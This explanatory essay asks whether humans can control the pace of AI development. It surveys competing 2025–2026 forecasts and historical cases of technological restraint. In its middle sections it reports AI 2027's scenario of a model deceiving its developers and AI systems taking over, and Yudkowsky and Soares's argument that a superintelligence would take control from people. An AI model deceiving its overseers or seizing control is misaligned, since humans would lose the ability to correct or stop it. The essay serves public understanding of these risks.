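# Can humans control the pace of AI long enough for it to solve the world's major problems?

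## What does it mean to command the pace of a technology?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems that do work that used to require human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or reading medical scans. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. They train large neural networks, which are programs that adjust billions of internal numbers until their output fits a vast body of examples. A *frontier model* is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time.

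Many people hope that AI will cure most diseases and end extreme poverty. They usually assume, without saying so, that people will still be able to slow, steer or stop AI development while those benefits arrive, and so can correct whatever goes wrong. Not everyone accepts this assumption. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion piece for *Time*, Marshall (2026) warned that the world is nearing a point where machines could take over key decisions from people. Whether the assumption holds depends on which of these abilities people would have to keep, and for how long.

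### Development, diffusion and control of running systems

People often conflate several things when they talk about "controlling AI". The *pace of AI development* is how quickly the abilities of the best AI systems improve. It depends on research talent, money, data and the supply of specialised chips. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use by firms, clinics, schools and households, and it can lag far behind development. The economist Robert Heilbroner points out in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone put one in a mill. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects AI to diffuse slowly too. According to *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his work, he thinks the economic contest between the United States and China will depend more on how well each spreads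 AI through its economy "over many decades" than on who invents the next system.

An operator has control over a running AI system if she can get it to do what she wants and can switch it off. This is different from controlling the pace of the technology. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend.

Someone can control how AI systems behave, where they are used, or how fast they are developed without controlling all three. A company could have systems that follow every instruction and still feel unable to slow down, because a rival would take its customers. A government could forbid hospitals to use AI without affecting the pace of development. A worldwide halt to training new models would not fix a misbehaving model that a bank already uses. But these kinds of control do affect each other. Once a society runs its hospitals and power grids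 on AI, switching it off becomes more disruptive. And if AI systems carry out the research that produces their successors, an operator who cannot control those systems cannot set the pace either.

### How much command, and in whose hands

*Command over the pace* is the practical ability of people and institutions to slow, redirect or stop AI development when they decide to. Legal power alone is not enough, since a parliament may have the authority to stop all AI research but no way to find out who is doing it. Delaying one model by a month takes much less command than holding every developer in the world to a lower speed for ten years. To judge how much command people have, one has to ask how large a slowdown they could bring about, how soon it would take effect, how long it would last and what they would have to give up for it.

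In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described the loss of mastery over technology as a decline in people's ability to know, judge or control their technical means. By that standard, a government that had authority over every data centre but did not know what the models inside could do would already have lost part of its command.

If AI development is not slowing, that alone does not show that humans have lost command of its pace, since perhaps nobody with the power to slow it wants to. But that explanation could be offered whenever development continues, even if nobody could slow it. Only an attempt to slow development, or a close look at the means for doing so, can show whether a government is unwilling or unable.

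A single company can hold back its own model or spend longer testing it, but it has little control over its rivals. A state can bind every company on its territory, and a state that hosts the makers of advanced chips can also constrain developers elsewhere by restricting chip sales. But states also compete with one another, and Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that this competition makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because a country that falls behind is open to attack or coercion. They study adoption, mostly of technology from abroad, but the same fear would plausibly make a government reluctant to hold back its own laboratories. States acting together could have the most control, provided they could agree and check on one another.

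### Two dates

Whether people can command the pace of AI for long enough depends on whether the benefit date comes before the loss date. The benefit date is when the hoped-for results reach people as treatment in clinics and income in households, not when a laboratory announces them. The loss date is the last day on which a serious attempt to slow or stop AI development would have worked. Neither date is exact. Cures will come disease by disease, and rich countries will probably get them before poor ones. The loss date could pass without anyone noticing, or it may never come.

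*Continued command* is the expectation that humans will still be able to set the pace of AI as it becomes much more capable. *Loss of command* is the expectation that they will lose this ability through competition, self-acceleration, dependence on AI or AI systems that resist control. Self-acceleration here means *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. It is "full" when it runs without human intervention or understanding. Some people expect it to lead to *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

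At any given time, the world is in one of four conditions:

| | People have command | People have lost command |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits have arrived** | Most diseases are curable, few people are destitute, and people can still slow or stop AI. | The cures and incomes are there, but nobody could halt AI development if it turned harmful. |
| **Benefits have not arrived** | People can stop AI, but trials, politics or their own caution have held the benefits back. | Nobody can halt AI development, and the diseases and the poverty remain. |

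People could lose command of AI and still benefit from it, since well-aligned systems might go on curing diseases after no one could stop them. But the outcome would then depend on developers having got alignment right beforehand, with no second try. If people kept command but the benefits never came, that would be a disappointment, and much worse for those who died waiting, but the survivors could try again.

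People can keep command by slowing down, and slowing down also moves the benefit date. *Pacing* is the mild form, in which developers deliberately slow the growth of AI abilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A rough model shows when the trade helps. Measure AI progress in years at today's speed. Let *a* be the progress it takes before AI is able enough to produce the benefit, and let *c* be the progress at which command fails. Let *d* be the years that clinical trials, factories and distribution then need, however able the AI. These are *bottlenecks*, steps that limit the overall speed of a process however fast the other steps become. If development runs at a fraction *s* of today's speed, the benefits arrive after *a/s + d* years and command fails after *c/s* years. The benefits come first if

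*d* < (*c* − *a*)/*s*.

In an invented example, *a* = 5, *d* = 10 and *c* = 12. At full speed the benefits arrive in year 15, three years after command fails. At half speed they arrive in year 20, and command lasts until year 24. In a second example, the benefits require AI as capable as the AI that escapes command, so *a* and *c* are both 12, and *d* = 3. At full speed the benefits again arrive in year 15, three years too late. At half speed they arrive in year 27 and command fails in year 24, so slowing down delays both events but leaves the three-year gap unchanged.

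The model leaves out several things. Safety research during the slower years might raise *c*. Rivalry or growing dependence might erode command over time, regardless of what AI systems can do. Choosing *s* also requires someone to have command already. But the model does isolate the useful question of whether the hoped-for cures and growth need AI more capable than any that people can still stop.

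### The Collingridge dilemma

Anyone who wants to slow a technology also has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, explained why that is hard. In a technology's early stages, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

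Collingridge used the example of the car, which the philosopher Marvin Croy retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were made and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but change is hard because other technologies have grown up around the car, and altering one means altering many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why the knowledge comes late. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only when people deploy it widely and build their economic and social life around it.

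Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling point to other remedies of his that later writers have neglected, including keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment, and preferring many small units to a few very large, capital-intensive ones. Frontier AI does not follow the last of these, since a few companies train their models in enormous data centres. But a government can find and switch off a handful of large sites far more easily than a thousand small ones.

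Croy identified a problem with the remedy of keeping technologies correctable. Correctability costs money, and if nobody in 1908 could predict air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out what monitoring it would cost or how much correctability was worth paying for. He answers that people are rarely completely ignorant of a technology's effects. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

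That seems right for AI as well, up to a point. Developers can extrapolate from one generation of models to the next, and people have warned of grave harm early. But each frontier model may bring abilities that nobody has yet studied in use, so the early period of ignorance keeps recurring while firms and households come to depend on the models they already have. AI can therefore present both halves of the dilemma at once. Collingridge, though, described control becoming harder. People would lose command completely only if control became too hard for them to achieve, or if AI systems defeated their attempts.

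### Does technology follow its own course?

An older and more radical view is that people may never really have been choosing. In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1954) argued that "technique", his term for all rational, efficient methods in every field, including administration and propaganda, had become autonomous and obeyed its own laws. But he saw this autonomy as a condition that arose in modern societies, so on his account it is at least not a law of nature. He believed the ancient Greeks had deliberately kept technique small, out of self-control.

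Heilbroner made a narrower and better case. He argued that productive technology develops in a roughly fixed order, so the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and nuclear power had to follow electricity. His evidence was that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology advances without great leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can often foresee the broad direction of progress decades ahead. The order holds because inventors can use only the knowledge that exists and need industries able to make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder because the metalworking of their day was barely good enough.

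The simultaneous discoveries should worry anyone hoping to slow AI, because if several teams are at the same frontier of knowledge, one that declines the next step merely leaves it to another. But Heilbroner's claim concerns the order of inventions, and he expressly declined to predict their timing. People might therefore be able to lengthen the intervals between inventions even if they can't change the order. He also granted that societies steer technology. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France and then England, but it didn't take hold in either country because it lacked government interest or market demand. It flourished in America, where the government backed it and labour was expensive.

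In Winner's version, people choose a technology for one purpose and get other changes that nobody chose. He calls this drift, and it requires neither a fixed order nor machines with a will. His example is the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps of northern Finland, reindeer herders who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s. Snowmobiles made round-ups faster, as the herders wanted. But herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Families who could not keep up with the cost of the machines dropped out of herding, and a highly equal society very quickly became unequal. Winner adds that drift becomes harder to reverse, because people who have come to rely on electricity, for example, must then build whatever power stations it requires.

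A simple reply to all this comes from Seymour Melman, a critic of American military industry, whom Winner himself quotes: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Somebody pays for each step in a technology's development, and somebody permits it. Calling a technology runaway hides those people and discourages anyone from confronting them. The reply has force for AI because frontier models need money, chips and electricity on a scale that only a few organisations can supply, and those organisations can be identified and located.

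In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) accepted that looking for the social forces behind machines is a useful corrective, but objected that, taken literally, this approach implies that technical things do not matter at all. Technical facts do matter to the pace of AI, because whether a model can do the work of an AI researcher changes how much time the people in charge have to act.

Heilbroner called his position a "soft determinism", a term he took from William James. He thought technology seems to drive history in periods when the forces of technical change have broken loose and the agencies for guiding them are "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On his account, institutions have to build that control, which takes time. Recursive self-improvement, if it goes far enough, would leave them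 less time to build it.

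## Who expects humans to stay in command of AI, and who expects them to lose it?

Four works from 2025 contain most of the arguments people now use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect humans to stay in command, because powerful technologies take decades to change a society. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research and leave people too little time to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody could control a superintelligence built by present methods. Jan Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence gradually, even if no AI system ever rebelled. Other writers say nobody should try to slow AI development.

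### The case for continued command

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect its effects to be profound but slow. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, developers build products on it, people start using the products, and then firms, professions and laws adapt. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

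They also deny that intelligence brings power by itself. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and say people have gained it by mastering tools. They see AI as another tool that makes its users more capable. In the future they describe, people spend more and more of their working time controlling AI systems. They think operators can do this without a scientific breakthrough and without first solving alignment, for instance by restricting what a system can access.

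Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's harms and benefits both come from its use, so people can intervene wherever someone decides to use it, and the speed at which AI abilities grow matters less. Their argument is mainly about diffusion and control of running systems. If they are right, people could have little control over the pace of AI development and still decide what AI does in their hospitals and courts. They oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence because they think such measures would do real damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to build resilience, a society's capacity to cope with shocks nobody predicted.

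The best objection comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group that Kokotajlo leads. It argues that the boldest users, not cautious hospitals, set the speed of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this mostly happened without their institutions' involvement. More importantly, AI companies, governments and armed forces could change the world with AI long before everyone else adopts it. An AI company faces little regulation and its staff are expert users, so not much stops it from handing its own research over to AI. If that research produced superintelligence, the company could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

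Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They said that figures like the one about doctors exaggerate AI use. Some of the doctors who use AI use it to transcribe dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. On recursive self-improvement (RSI), they said the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design can't remove them. The figures are good evidence about hospitals, but they don't settle how fast AI companies will move, because those companies can automate their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this weakness. They wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, "and it is more likely that we're wrong if ...".

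The progress of 2026 has changed what they stress, but not their central claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He took that prospect seriously but was not very worried about it. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will, among other things, test how close AI is to improving itself. They expect AI abilities to keep growing quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how those abilities affect society. However, they now write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", which is more than the 2025 essay called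 for, with its emphasis on continuity with the past.

### Automated research and a race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes the loss of command through a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company trains AI mainly to speed up its own research. AI takes over the programming first and then the research, and each model helps build a better one sooner. By late 2027 the human staff can barely follow the work. China has stolen one of the company's models, and a Chinese rival is only months behind. Then OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model is deceiving them. The company can stop using the model and risk losing its lead, or carry on with a system it can't trust. In one ending it carries on, and AI systems eventually take over and wipe out humanity. In the other it slows down and regains control, but a handful of people end up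 with enormous power.

Humans lose command in this story because faster research leaves less time between noticing a problem and having to act on it, and rivalry makes stopping look more dangerous than continuing. Neither would be enough alone, since a company without rivals could stop as soon as it became suspicious of its model, and a slow race would give governments time to negotiate.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both camps published in Asterisk in November 2025, identifies the premise they disagree about. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI would no longer be a normal technology if someone built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment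 and that people should not give present AI autonomous control of critical systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI inside a laboratory. They think the AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. They also expect every safeguard other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect such safeguards to keep helping.

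Even people who work on frontier AI disagree about that acceleration. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about it. An explosion driven by software alone would require AI to get vastly better at research with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is thin and gives it a 10 to 20% chance of happening over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects present weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data AI needs to learn anything, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. The AI Futures Project points out that faster learning is possible, since teenagers learn to drive within months. But this doesn't show that automated researchers would discover how to do it without many more chips. Kokotajlo and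 Erdil agree that even the lower odds are high enough for the world to need a plan.

The dates in these forecasts have moved a good deal. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median year for strong AGI, the year by which he thought it as likely as not to exist, was 2028. By November 2025 his median was 2030, and two co-authors gave 2033 and 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A forecast that moves this much in nineteen months is a weak guide to the exact year, but the mechanism it describes would work the same way in 2035.

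Kokotajlo does not think losing command is inevitable. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country can verify the other's compliance, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and the two countries use the time to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Kokotajlo evidently believes that people can still control the pace of AI but will lose that control if they don't use it soon. Kokotajlo told Patel that without a substantial slowdown, misaligned AI systems will probably be "running the show in a couple years".

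### A superintelligence that nobody can control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's, it would cause human extinction. They think a slower race to build it would only postpone the disaster unless people used the time to learn something fundamentally new about AI.

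They argue that engineers don't design an AI's motives. Engineers train the system until it performs well, but nobody can tell from its internal numbers what it wants, and it may perform well without wanting what its trainers want. The book compares this with evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar because sugar was nourishing. Humans later invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. In the same way, a very capable AI could end up with aims that nobody chose. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so the AI would have a reason to take control away from people. If it were far more intelligent than they are, it would succeed.

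The last step makes the problem much worse than ordinary engineering. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Engineers usually learn from reactors and rockets that fail, but after this failure nobody would be left to learn. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable would then be useless. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. In an opinion piece for *Time*, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) also called for a ban and urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

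*Against Doom & Pause AI* collects objections to predictions of AI doom. Its author, Gyges, sees evidence that alignment is solvable in the fact that anyone can now convey to a computer what people mean and prefer, which nobody could do ten years ago. Gyges also disputes the common argument that an AI will probably have harmful goals because far more possible goals are harmful than harmless. Creationists use the same reasoning when they say that working proteins could never have evolved because most possible proteins do nothing. Both arguments assume random selection, but neither evolution nor training selects at random. Gyges also quotes other critics, who say that people can use each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

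Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of an online essay against building such systems, makes the same point with the example of a psychopath, who knows how others expect people to behave and behaves that way when it is useful. This is a fair reason not to treat today's good behaviour as proof of safety. It also makes the book's thesis very hard to test before the event, and Gyges complains that believers in inevitable doom name nothing that would change their minds. The argument that relies on help from each generation of AI also has a gap, because it assumes that people will be able to tell whether the current generation is controllable before they rely on it.

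### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose command even if AI systems never seized power. States, markets and cultures treat people tolerably well in large part because they need people's cooperation. Employers have to pay workers to get work done. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore all of them for long. People also have influence through voting and shopping.

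AI could remove that protection step by step. Firms replace some workers with AI because it is cheaper, and rivals that refuse lose business. Wages become a smaller part of the economy. Governments come to collect most of their revenue from AI companies, so they need little from their citizens, like rulers who live off oil. AI systems write and select more of what people read and watch, which affects what voters ask for. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that have grown rich from AI can pay to influence the laws that might have restrained them. People may keep the right to vote but have little influence over what happens.

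Keep The Future Human describes how this might look to a chief executive whose competitors use AI advisers. The executive gets one too. Its advice is consistently good and comes faster than anyone can check, until the executive's job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". This goes further than the drift in Winner's story of the snowmobile, in which the herders came to depend on their machines but still had to drive them.

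If AI advisers are loyal, however, they could warn citizens that citizens were losing influence, and voters could choose to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its user doesn't solve a problem that comes from competition among the users. The executive's adviser may be entirely loyal and still correctly recommend replacing the staff. This reply is convincing about firms but less so about governments, which can change the rules for every firm at once, as they did when they banned child labour. Governments would have to act, though, while voters still had enough influence to make them.

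People might also steer AI so that it still depends on them. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI can develop in several directions, and that researchers could put more effort into systems that extend what workers can do. They attribute the present bias towards automation partly to the culture of computer science and partly to economic incentives. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, economic incentives are what drive people out, so someone would have to change the incentives as well as the research.

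### The case against a brake

Accelerationists, who favour building AI as fast as possible, would rather people did not try to control the pace. One reason, given by the investor Marc Andreessen in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), is that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned of the dangers of superintelligence for decades, reversed Yudkowsky and Soares's title in a passage that Gyges quotes, writing that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". But Bostrom is asking policymakers to weigh benefits against risks, which is less than accelerationists want.

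Accelerationists also see speed and competition as protection. They argue that if many companies and countries have powerful AI, none can dominate the rest, and defenders can use AI against attackers. A pause, in their view, would favour whoever ignored it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a national version of this argument, rejecting Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier technologies and concluding that the West must not slow its defensive abilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. These two ideas of protection conflict, because rivals can keep each other in check only while they are roughly level, but a country that relies on being ahead wants its rivals to fall behind.

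Some people oppose a pause but don't want maximum speed. Gyges considers AI a roughly normal science with serious risks, and would rather see safety tests, conditions for releasing models and research into how models work. Gyges also cites a policy essay's prediction that campaigns for a pause will probably fail and make AI politics worse.

Keep The Future Human lists four ways a race for AGI could end: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the rivals destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. If nobody can control a superintelligence, having several competing ones would protect people no better than having one. After accelerationists criticised the plan to delay superintelligence, Kokotajlo told Semafor that anyone who wants the growth and abundance has to avoid the risks first.

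The usual reply to pessimists is that control is easier than they think. Gyges adds that AI needs too much electricity for a system to improve itself explosively in somebody's basement, and that perhaps five companies do frontier research. Both points make secret projects less worrying, and the small number of companies also weakens the claim that trying to control the pace is hopeless.

### The facts in dispute

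Values account for part of this quarrel, since people differ over how much risk a faster cure is worth. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact:

- How quickly can AI improve itself? If AI has to learn from slow experience in the real world, institutions will have years in which to notice mistakes and correct them. If it can improve mostly inside data centres, they may have months.
- Does alignment that works on today's systems carry over to much stronger ones? Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. If alignment does carry over, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, but Kulveit and colleagues could still be right.
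- How strongly does competition bind the competitors? *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* both assume that whoever holds back loses. An agreement that rivals could check would weaken that assumption, and so would a large lead for one side.
- How much of the benefit depends on the most capable systems? Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials could hold up cures even if AI finds drugs quickly, and in that case slower AI development might cost patients little. In the delay that Kokotajlo's group proposes, the economy still grows extremely fast. The accelerationists' argument about lost lives is strongest if the cures have to wait for superintelligence.

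## Have societies held back technologies they wanted?

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks people have chosen not to build many valuable technologies that they could have built, which would mean that competition does not make restraint impossible. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists fields that seem to have moved far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, collecting only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of harms that would fall on others.

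### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could splice DNA from one species into the bacteria of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some feared that an escaped strain would spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

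Everyone complied with the request to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, although no law backed it and nobody inspected the laboratories, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, recorded that an overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to resume under safe conditions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued detailed rules in 1976 and could enforce them by withholding money. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some experiments required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would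 survive outside the laboratory.

Historians have since given a less flattering account. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. Genentech, a new company, avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, because the rules covered natural ones.

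The NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978. *Scientific slop*, a paper about AI's effect on genomics, blames competitive pressure for the abandonment of most restrictions within a decade. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say instead that biologists had greatly overstated the danger and loosened the rules as they learned more. Yi's account includes both motives. Dropping a precaution once the danger looks small is not a failure of restraint, but it left untested whether the rules would have held if the danger had been real and the profits large.

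The pause did little harm, and restrictions may even have helped the industry. Scheffler (2025) argues this from the history of Boston in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all recombinant DNA work for three months, then wrote rules stricter than the NIH's. Biotechnology companies came to prefer towns with settled rules because they could invest there without fearing a sudden public revolt. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of them.

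### Heritable gene editing

A child born from a gene-edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. Most European Union countries have ratified a convention that prohibits such editing, and Germany, Canada and Australia have banned it by statute, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024). *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 of the 106 countries surveyed. The Center for Genetics and Society noted that none of the countries allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Grace finds this striking because countries reached this position largely without explicit coordination, even though editing might make them more competitive.

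In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A court later revealed a third baby. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000), according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. China punished him, but its officials had not stopped him in time. Anyone with a fertility laboratory and the right skills can break a ban on such work, and the violation may stay hidden until the scientist makes it public.

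The restraint is now under more pressure. Undark (2026) named three start-ups that had considered editing embryos for pregnancies, one of which closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie now runs Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026). A team at Columbia University has edited embryos that it did not intend for pregnancy. The biochemist Alexis Komor told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academic laboratories. Three professional bodies have reaffirmed their call for a ten-year worldwide moratorium (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

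In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) give a lack of medical need as one reason to wait. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead. Few people have therefore had a strong reason to break the ban, which makes this case weaker evidence about whether societies can hold back a technology that almost everyone wants.

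### Nuclear weapons

States badly wanted nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and notes that states abandoned most of them.

Treaties helped limit nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect violations from a distance, for example by measuring fallout. But they went on testing underground, and France and China didn't join the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear test explosions has never come into force, but only India, Pakistan and North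 Korea are known to have tested since then.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. Many other states were willing to go without nuclear weapons because an ally protected them. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested weapons keep them, and the combined American and Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

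Restraint slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century but did much less to hold back the countries leading in their development. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the leading developers set its pace.

Hidden violations are even harder to deal with. The Biological Weapons Convention has 188 member states but no system for checking whether they comply. Imperiale and Casadevall credit it with fifty years in which no state is known to have attacked another with a biological weapon. But the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

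### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but they soon agreed to give them up entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

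Rich countries paid for much of poor countries' switch away from CFCs. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and every country eventually joined. Governments report what their industries produce, and scientists can check those reports by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

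The restraint on CFCs has lasted almost forty years and is the most complete of the five. It also required the least sacrifice, because people cared more about keeping food cold than about using CFCs to do it, and chemical companies could sell them substitutes.

### Civil nuclear power

Many countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it heavily. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last one in 2023. Governments could easily check compliance because power stations are very hard to build in secret.

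Caution about nuclear power may have killed people, because countries that build fewer reactors often burn more coal, and coal smoke is deadly. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this restraint loses between 1,000 and 10,000 lives a year and between $1 billion and $10 billion. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but even the low one is a serious loss. Regulators are cautious partly because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a reactor that fails than for rejecting one that would have saved lives.

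Restricting the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. Construction costs had been falling as engineers gained experience. But from about 1970, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer designs, so they learned less about building plants cheaply and safely.

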